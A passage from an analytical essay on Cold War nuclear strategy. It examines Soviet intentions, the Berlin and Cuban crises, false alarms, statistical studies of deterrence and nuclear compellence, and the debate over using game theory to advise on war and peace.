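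These records do not make clear which reason decided the matter. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) finds that neither the leading theories nor the leading histories fully explain what American leaders chose to do about nuclear weapons. Officials who wanted money for a build-up had an interest in making war look unattractive. Still, the drafters gave moral reasons in a top-secret paper, where they had no need to impress the public. The presidents seem to have had both the moral scruples that Field can cite and the fear of retaliation that Zagare can cite.

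### What Soviet leaders wanted

American officials had to guess at Soviet aims. In 1954, National Security Council planners ranked six of them, with the security of the regime first and the spread of communism worldwide last. They thought a deliberate Soviet attack was unlikely within five years if the West stayed strong and determined, but that general war might come as the climax of a series of moves that neither side had intended to end in war.

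Russian archives, partly opened after 1991, mostly support this ranking. Stalin did expect another great war. The Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas remembered him saying in 1945 that the Soviet Union would recover in fifteen or twenty years and then "have another go at it". In October 1950, urging Mao Zedong to send troops to Korea, Stalin told him that if war was inevitable, it should come now and not in a few years, when Japan would be an American ally again. Blair attributed the same argument to von Neumann, with the sides reversed.

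Yet Stalin did not act on it. He withdrew from Iran in 1946 under Western pressure, and during the Berlin blockade his forces did not shoot down the transport aircraft. He let North Korea invade the South in 1950 only after he wrongly concluded that the United States would probably stay out. When American troops then advanced north and China hesitated to help, he told the North Koreans to prepare to evacuate and did not send the Soviet army. His telegram to Mao was meant to get China to fight, so it is weak evidence of what he would have done himself.

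In February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev changed Soviet doctrine by telling the Communist Party that war with the capitalist countries was not inevitable. He later threatened the West repeatedly over Berlin and boasted of missiles he did not have, but he did so to win concessions. Soviet officers meanwhile planned to strike first if they detected an attack coming. Marshal Pavel Rotmistrov argued for this in a military journal in 1955 and distinguished it from preventive war, much as NSC 68 had done. A false warning could have led two governments with such plans into a war even if neither wanted it.

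The Soviet evidence therefore supports von Neumann's view that the Soviet government was hostile and thought in terms of war, but not the belief that war was certain. Some of Stalin's caution was surely a response to American strength, so it does not show that he would have been as careful with a weak United States. Nobody in Washington could read his telegrams in 1950, but an adviser could see that he had backed down in Iran and over Berlin, which was evidence against treating war as inevitable.

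Szilard (1958), in a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Endicott House, explained why war had looked more and more likely. Most disputes since 1945 had some military importance, so settling one would have improved one side's chances in the next war. Neither side could compromise on who would win that war, so the disputes accumulated. He expected these disputes to matter less once both countries had missiles that no surprise attack could destroy. On this account, the danger came partly from weapons technology and could fall even if neither government changed its character.

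### Berlin, 1961

In the summer of 1961, Khrushchev threatened to end Western access to Berlin, and the crisis led Carl Kaysen to study a first strike. The existing American war plan called for an attack with the whole nuclear force on cities as well as military targets across the communist world, including China. Kaysen instead proposed sending a limited number of low-flying bombers against Soviet nuclear forces alone. He judged it might well work, but even his estimate of American deaths ran into the millions. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's closest aide, reportedly told him he was crazy.

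Officials in Washington disagreed about how many weapons such a strike would have to destroy. Satellite photographs suggested that the Soviet Union had a handful of intercontinental missiles. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers, told Kennedy in September that there might be many more that the cameras had missed. He also argued that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first, as soon as it had located the main Soviet nuclear forces. Power's advice was contradictory, because the more hidden missiles there were, the less likely a first strike was to disarm the enemy.

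Kennedy asked whether the Air Force could achieve surprise, but he did not order an attack, and in October Khrushchev dropped his deadline. Field counts this as one of several times that advocates of a first strike lost the argument. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes from such cases that no president facing a real prospect of nuclear war thought nuclear dominance achievable or safe. Berlin is the hardest test of that claim because the United States came closer to dominance in 1961 than it would again, but the few Soviet weapons a first strike might have missed were enough to deter it.

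### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs recommended bombing the island and then invading it. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Those who favoured invasion had badly misjudged the forces their troops would face. American intelligence estimated that there were about 10,000 Soviet soldiers in Cuba, but there were more than 40,000. The Soviet force also had nearly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons, which American officials did not learn about until decades later. An analyst who modelled the crisis as a game that October would have left out the option of a nuclear attack on the landing force, and estimating the payoffs more carefully would not have corrected that omission.

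Neither leader fully controlled his own side. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft without asking Moscow. On the same day, another American aircraft strayed over Siberia. Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, urged Khrushchev to use nuclear weapons first if the Americans invaded. Khrushchev refused, replying that this would have started a thermonuclear world war. Truman and Eisenhower had also refused when advisers urged a first strike.

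American destroyers were meanwhile dropping small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. The submarine was overheated and had been out of touch with Moscow, and the Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one officer on board, the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer, helped to calm him. Other witnesses gave less dramatic accounts. A payoff table represents the Soviet Union as a single player choosing whether to attack, but that afternoon the decision may have rested with a few men on the submarine.

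### What the absence of nuclear war proves

Two later false alarms came in quieter years. On 9 November 1979, a training exercise got into the live warning system, and screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off before officers checked the radars and satellites and found no missiles. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system showed five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he did not think a real attack would begin with only five missiles. He could not have launched a counterattack himself, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion, so it is too simple to say that he alone prevented a war.

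Such incidents are ambiguous, because they show that warnings failed but also that people caught the failures. Szilard had said in 1958 that nobody could completely rule out an all-out war caused by accident or a serious error of judgement. He thought invulnerable missiles would help, because a government sure it could retaliate could wait days before doing so. By 1983 both countries had such missiles on submarines, but they still had land-based missiles that they might lose by waiting.

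The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* cites almost 70 years without nuclear use and contrasts the falling risk with the continuing rhetoric of fear. This peaceful record is evidence that the danger was small, but its strength depends on which risks one compares.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 10 peaceful years | Chance of 40 peaceful years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 96% |
| 1% | 90% | 67% |
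| 2% | 82% | 45% |
| 5% | 60% | 13% |
| 10% | 35% | 1.5% |

Someone who in 1950 thought yearly risks of war of 0.1 per cent and 5 per cent equally likely should still have given the higher figure a 38 per cent chance of being right after ten peaceful years, and a 12 per cent chance after forty. If he had been sure that war would come by 1990, he would have been wrong. But an adviser who put the risk at 5 per cent a year for the 1950s alone was predicting that peace was more likely than war. The quiet years after 1970 are weak evidence of the risk in 1950, because weapons, leaders and warning systems had all changed.

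The same arithmetic applies to a single crisis. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and one in two. His adviser McGeorge Bundy later thought it might have been one in a hundred. Both estimates made peace at least as likely as war, so the absence of war is little evidence of which man was right.

People who know how a story ended also tend to think they could have predicted it. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas and told some of them how it had ended. Those who were told an outcome thought it had been more likely from the start, and few realised that this knowledge had affected their judgement.

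Survivorship bias is a different problem. People can look back calmly on 1962 only because it ended well, and an all-out war might have left few historians to call the danger obvious. The bias is weaker for the late 1940s, since a war fought with a few dozen atomic bombs would have left plenty of people to write about it.

Peace does not prove that deterrence worked because, as Zagare concedes, one or both sides may never have wanted to attack. The evidence has to come from records of leaders holding back because they feared retaliation, such as Eisenhower's remarks about ruined cities. Far fewer such records exist from Moscow.

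Judging von Neumann's reported advice by its outcome is even harder, because the government didn't take it. Historians can see what happened after the United States waited, but not what would have happened if it had attacked in 1946 or 1950. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, calls this problem "writing the history that never happened", and notes that good historians accept an uncertainty that policymakers find unsatisfying. The best evidence of how an attack would have gone is a 1950 estimate by Truman's advisers, who expected it to lead to a long war and the loss of western Europe.

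## Studies of many crises and the dispute over formal models

Political scientists have compared many crises to find out how often threats work. Their answers matter for von Neumann's reported advice. If deterrence usually works, waiting was safer than he thought. If governments usually give in to a nuclear threat, the United States might have used its monopoly before 1949 to get what it wanted without war.

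### Counting deterrence

Successful deterrence often leaves no record to count, because a government may consider an invasion, think about the likely response and drop the idea without writing anything down. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 article in the journal International Organization, treats the absence of direct war between great powers as the defining feature of international politics since 1945, and notes that some scholars credit the fear of a nuclear exchange. But nobody can compare those decades with the same decades without nuclear weapons.

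Researchers have therefore concentrated on crises in which one state seemed about to attack another and a third state threatened to defend the victim. They call this extended immediate deterrence. It is "extended" because the threat protects another state, and "immediate" because it responds to a particular challenge. General deterrence, by contrast, keeps a rival from making the challenge at all.

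Paul Huth and Bruce Russett identified 58 crises of this kind and judged that the threat had succeeded in 34, or almost 60 per cent. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein used the same definition but accepted only ten of the cases and found at most two successes. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, points out that even their one robust success is doubtful, because the United States stopped Turkey from invading Cyprus in 1964 with a threat to suspend economic aid, not a threat of force.

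The four researchers disagreed about how to establish what a government intended. Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour, such as official statements and troop movements. Lebow and Stein replied that governments move troops for many reasons, and they wanted historical evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack and the defender seriously meant to resist. Huth and Russett objected that Lebow and Stein had no fixed rules for weighing such evidence. Without such rules, a researcher who knows how a crisis ended may infer the leaders' intentions from the outcome.

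### Which crises happen

Fearon thinks better archives would not have settled this argument, because leaders choose which crises to enter. A challenger who expects firm resistance usually does not start a crisis. The few who start one anyway tend to want something badly enough to risk war, so a threat is unlikely to stop them.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading the result can be. Suppose there are 200 possible disputes, and the defender looks committed in 100 of them and half-hearted in the other 100. Each group has 20 challengers who are determined to attack whatever happens and 80 who are opportunists. Opportunists leave committed defenders alone but challenge half-hearted ones, and half of the opportunists who do so back down if the defender then makes a threat.

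| | Defender looks committed | Defender looks half-hearted |
|---|---|---|
| Possible disputes | 100 | 100 |
| Disputes that become crises | 20 | 100 |
| Crises in which a threat prevents an attack | 0 | 40 |
| Success rate in crises | 0% | 40% |
| Disputes that end without an attack | 80 | 40 |

Looking committed prevents twice as many attacks. But a researcher who studies only the 120 crises will find that committed defenders always fail. If the researcher also excludes the half-hearted threats because deterrence theory is about credible ones, the overall success rate falls from 33 per cent to zero. Fearon argues that Lebow and Stein did something like this when they excluded cases where the threats were not credible.

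So neither 60 per cent nor 20 per cent is an estimate of the chance that American forces would have deterred Stalin. If he never seriously considered attacking western Europe because he expected a war with the United States, no list of crises would include that success. The counts may also overstate how well threats work, since some of the opportunists in a real sample might have backed down without a threat.

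### Schelling's bargaining tactics

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling described ways to win a crisis by seizing the initiative, such as making a commitment so firm that a rational opponent must give way. Zagare writes that large studies by Huth and by Vesna Danilovic have found these tactics "empirically dubious".

*Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (Huth 1988) applied probit analysis, a statistical method for estimating how conditions change the probability of an outcome, to 58 cases. Defenders did better if they could deny the attacker a quick victory and if they answered firmness with firmness and concessions with concessions. A record of backing down made deterrence more likely to fail, but so did a record of refusing to compromise. Huth's results suggest that real opponents often respond to a side that cannot back down by refusing to back down themselves, whereas in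 the game of chicken a driver who can never swerve wins.

Danilovic argues in *When the Stakes Are High* that the credibility of a major power's threat comes largely from its national interests, which an opponent can see without any dramatic commitment. In disputes between major powers from 1895 to 1985, the powers' interests in the region strongly affected both whether a crisis began and how it ended. Because the analysis covers how crises begin, Fearon's objection applies less to it than to a study that starts once the threats have been made.

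The evidence against Schelling's tactics is still weaker than it looks. A government with obvious interests at stake has little need to give up its option to retreat, so leaders may use these tactics mainly when their threats are hard to believe. Such crises may be more likely to end badly whatever tactics leaders choose. But the studies do count against recommending inflexibility as a general rule. In *Flexibility and Firmness in Crisis Bargaining*, Danilovic and Clare (2021) found that crises tend to end peacefully, without one-sided concessions, when both sides combine firmness with flexibility.

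Huth, Gelpi and Bennett examined 97 deterrence encounters between great powers and found considerable support for hypotheses from deterrence theory. They found none for hypotheses from structural realism, which explains war by the distribution of power among states. Support for deterrence theory is not specifically support for game theory, because people who know no game theory also expect a stronger and more willing defender to be harder to attack.

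### Whether more weapons win crises

Compellence, another of Schelling's terms, means forcing an opponent to do something, such as withdraw an army or close an atomic plant. The ultimatum Laurence proposed in 1948 was compellence. The Stimson Center argues that advocates of nuclear superiority confuse it with deterrence by expecting weapons that prevent an attack to extract political concessions as well.

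Two studies in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization* reached opposite conclusions about nuclear superiority. Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* analysed 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, divided into 52 pairings of opponents. States with more nuclear weapons than their opponents were more likely to achieve their goals. Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* examined 210 compellent threats, 50 of them by nuclear-armed states. It counted a threat as successful if the target complied without the challenger having to use force. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other states 32 per cent. A nuclear monopoly over the target brought no statistical advantage.

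Sechser and Fuhrmann argued on Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, that this is not the pattern to expect if nuclear weapons are useful for coercion. But it does not show that the weapons make threats weaker, because with samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of 12 percentage points or more about one time in ten.

Kroenig's explanation is that a superior state would suffer less in a nuclear war and so can run a greater risk of one. Suppose winning a crisis is worth V, giving way is worth 0 and a nuclear war would mean a loss of L. Holding out is then worthwhile as long as the risk of war is below V/(V + L). If V is 10 for both sides, a state that would lose 40 in a war can accept a risk of up to 20 per cent, and one that would lose 90 can accept only up to 10 per cent, so the inferior side should give way first.

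In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Charles Glaser objected that Kroenig had not answered the older argument that superiority hardly matters once each side can destroy the other. The formula helps to explain why it hardly matters, since losses of 990 and 1,090 give acceptable risks of 1 per cent and 0.9 per cent, a difference that no leader could perceive in a crisis. If the inferior state cares twice as much about the dispute, its acceptable risk rises to 1.8 per cent and it should outlast its stronger opponent.

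The statistical result is also fragile. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that the effect of superiority depended heavily on how he had coded the crises and which statistical model he had chosen. They pointed instead to an assured second-strike capability. The 52 pairings also come from only 20 crises, so they are not independent tests. If superior states had a 60 per cent chance of winning each crisis, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that they won no more than half of 20 independent crises, so a real advantage could easily go unnoticed.

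The 2013 studies also included many disputes in which nobody made a nuclear threat. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, looked only at cases with such a threat. In a 2024 draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, they counted ten nuclear threats of this kind since 1945 and judged that three had at least partly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969.

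| Study | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kroenig | 52 pairings in 20 crises, with nuclear weapons on both sides | The state with more weapons was more likely to win |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 210 compellent threats, 50 by nuclear-armed states | Nuclear-armed states succeeded 20% of the time, others 32% |
| Downes and Glaser | 10 nuclear compellent threats | 30% succeeded |

Downes and Glaser think both sides in the debate neglected selection. A state that expects a nuclear threat and enters the crisis anyway has already taken the other side's weapons into account, so the balance of weapons should not predict who wins. A state that does not expect the threat has to reconsider, and may concede if the other side has a large nuclear advantage. They give Japan as an example of a state that was surprised.

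The Soviet Union in 1948 would not have been surprised in this way, because Stalin knew about the American monopoly. His withdrawal from Iran in 1946 shows that he could give way under pressure, but closing his atomic plants would have been a much larger concession. Three successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, a range that is almost useless to a government deciding whether to send an ultimatum.

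Statistical studies may never agree on how nuclear weapons affect the outcomes of crises. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) observes that studies have found no effect, a limited effect or a substantial effect, and attributes this to real differences between crises. If some outcomes depend on fear of a surprise attack and others on which side cares more about the dispute, an average across all crises describes none of them well.

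### Forty years of argument about models

Few people objected when military analysts adopted game theory for tactical problems. According to Zagare, the backlash came when strategists began to apply it to war and peace between the superpowers, and some of the critics were game theorists. Morgenstern wrote in 1961 that Schelling's tactics would be "dangerous should they have an influence on policy". Rapoport, who attacked the strategists in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), later called the tactics bizarre. He thought strategists assigned precise numbers to values and probabilities that nobody knew, and that their reasoning left no room for conscience.

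British scientists with experience of wartime operations research were also sceptical. The physicist Patrick Blackett, who had helped found the subject, stressed that wartime analysts worked from records of real operations, such as hundreds of attacks on submarines, but nobody had such records of nuclear war. Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist who had studied the effects of bombing, became chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence in 1960. Zagare lists him among those who objected to treating war and peace as a mere "game".

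Strategists replied that the critics had exaggerated their reliance on game theory, and RAND's record largely supports them. Morgenstern defended the theory itself in a 1964 speech to NATO experts at Toulon, answering the charge that it was too simple for real strategy (Bazalgette, Boisset and Langlois-Berthelot, *Game theory*, 2023). He could make both arguments without contradiction, because a sound theory can have dangerous applications.

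Game theory then almost disappeared from the study of international relations until around 1980. Zagare says this happened partly because strategists thought Schelling had said everything a game theorist could say about deterrence.

In 1989 Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal defended the rational theory of deterrence against Lebow and Stein. Achen and Snidal argued that case studies make deterrence look less effective than it is because they concentrate on crises, in which general deterrence has already failed. They also held that the theory requires only that leaders act as if they had weighed gains and losses, not that they actually think this way. Lebow and Stein replied that leaders under strong domestic or strategic pressure misread warnings, so they may ignore a threat, or the threat may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

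Both sides had a point. Fearon's example supports the complaint about case studies, and it applies to Huth and Russett's statistics as well. But the "as if" argument is a better defence of forecasts than of advice. An insurer can predict the number of accidents next year without knowing what any driver is thinking, but a president about to threaten a particular government needs to know whether its leader will understand the threat.

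By 1999 formal models were part of the mainstream, and Stephen Walt, a political scientist who studies alliances, feared that they would take over security studies. He argued that formal theorists valued logical consistency more than originality and evidence, often proved what scholars already knew, and neglected questions that did not suit their methods. Lisa Martin replied that formal work was far from dominating the field and that several methods could coexist. Robert Powell described modelling as a long conversation in which one scholar states an argument precisely, others find the assumption that produces an implausible result, and someone builds a new model without that assumption.

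Zagare defended logical consistency by arguing, as he also did against Schelling, that no evidence can count against a theory that contradicts itself. He is right, but Walt's complaint still holds, because a consistent theory can be false or trivial. It becomes useful only when somebody tests it. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare cites Stephen Quackenbush's statistical tests of the models that Zagare and Kilgour developed.

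### What a better model can repair

Critics of game theory often treat very different faults as one. One such fault is choosing the wrong game, which a theorist can correct. In one of Zagare's models, a challenger decides whether to make a demand, the defender decides whether to resist, and the challenger then holds firm or backs down. If war is the worst outcome for both, the defender would resist a demand because it expects the challenger to back down. The challenger foresees this and makes no demand, so deterrence works even though the defender would rather concede than fight.

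Now suppose the challenger would rather fight than back down, and nothing else changes. The defender concedes, so the challenger makes the demand. The usual advice to a defender is to make its threats more credible, but here the change in the challenger's preferences decides the outcome. A game that represents only the defender's threat cannot show this.

The choice of game can also shape policy in ways that are hard to reverse. Amadae links the use of the prisoner's dilemma to Presidential Directive 59, in which Jimmy Carter committed the United States in 1980 to preparing for a long nuclear war, although he had entered office hoping for disarmament. But she also describes the influence of James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary who favoured limited nuclear options, and cites another scholar who thinks Carter's advisers simply changed their view of the Soviet Union. A better game might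 have led to a different policy only if the use of the prisoner's dilemma had led to the directive.

Mistakes about payoffs are harder to correct. A theorist can try several values and report where the recommendation changes, as with the thresholds for a first strike. This helps an adviser see which disagreements matter, but not how much Stalin wanted Berlin or how many foreign deaths an American president ought to accept.

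The same is true of probabilities, and Blackett's objection to them is still a good one. Bazalgette and colleagues expect more from modern computing, which can handle many more factors, and from Bayesian statistics, which provide a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The rule requires a starting probability and evidence. There is plenty of evidence for a network under constant attack from hackers, but only ten nuclear compellent threats are on record, so two analysts who start with very different probabilities will usually still disagree after applying the rule.

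Modellers can partly correct the assumption that a state is a single rational player by adding generals, allies and rival ministers as separate players, or by allowing for mistakes. Adding players does not solve the whole problem, however. The psychologist Charles Osgood, whose ideas Weintraub discusses, doubted that people keep thinking rationally under the tension of a nuclear confrontation. He therefore proposed GRIT, a series of small concessions meant to reduce the tension by inviting the other side to respond in kind. A modeller can include a probability that a tired submarine captain will misjudge his orders, but has no good way of estimating it.

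Even when the game and the payoffs are right, the theory sometimes allows several outcomes. In Zagare's game with retaliation, peace and war are both subgame perfect equilibria. Zagare expects rational states to choose peace, which is plausible if they can talk and believe each other. But he concedes that deterrence can be consistent with rational choice without being robust or nearly certain. Theorists can narrow the outcomes by making further assumptions about what the players expect, but diplomats and intelligence officers have to judge whether two actual governments share those expectations.

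A different problem is that mathematics lends authority to a conclusion, and a better model may make this worse. Weintraub describes a Cold War belief that fixed rules could replace judgement, which was attractive because decisions about nuclear war seemed too important to leave to human reason alone. A minister is less likely to dispute thousands of equations than a table of four boxes, though both may rest on the same doubtful assumption.

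Powell's view of modelling offers a partial remedy, since a written assumption is easier to attack than a hidden one. It works only if someone who disagrees can read the model and object before the decision. Arguments can also gain such authority without mathematics. Amadae quotes Achen and Snidal as saying that the power of rational deterrence theory is "conceptual, not mathematical", and that no other theory had nearly as much influence on American foreign policy. Blair's version of von Neumann's argument contains no equations, and people may have trusted it because it came from a great mathematician.

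### Bridges and nuclear strategy

Zagare's comparison with engineering works well for faults in a particular model. If a bridge falls because somebody misjudged the wind, engineers correct the estimate and keep the laws of mechanics. Likewise, an analyst's mistake about Soviet payoffs is no reason to reject the minimax theorem or Nash's definition of equilibrium.

People trust engineers because thousands of bridges are standing, and game theorists have much less to show in nuclear strategy. Kent's study of missile defence is probably their best example. Engineers can also test a steel bar until it breaks and measure the traffic on existing bridges, while Kroenig had 20 crises to work with. Governments study each other's strategies and adapt, whereas the properties of steel do not depend on the bridge's design. And a badly designed deterrence policy, unlike a badly designed bridge, can last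 for decades if no enemy tests it.

An engineer who is unsure about the load can make a bridge twice as strong as her calculations require, and if she was too cautious, she has only wasted some money. An adviser in 1950 who was unsure about Soviet intentions could not add a similar safety margin by recommending an attack. An attack would have been a catastrophe if the Soviet Union never meant to fight, though waiting was also dangerous if war was coming. The closest equivalent to a safety margin was to make American bombers harder to destroy, which was useful whether or not his forecast was right.
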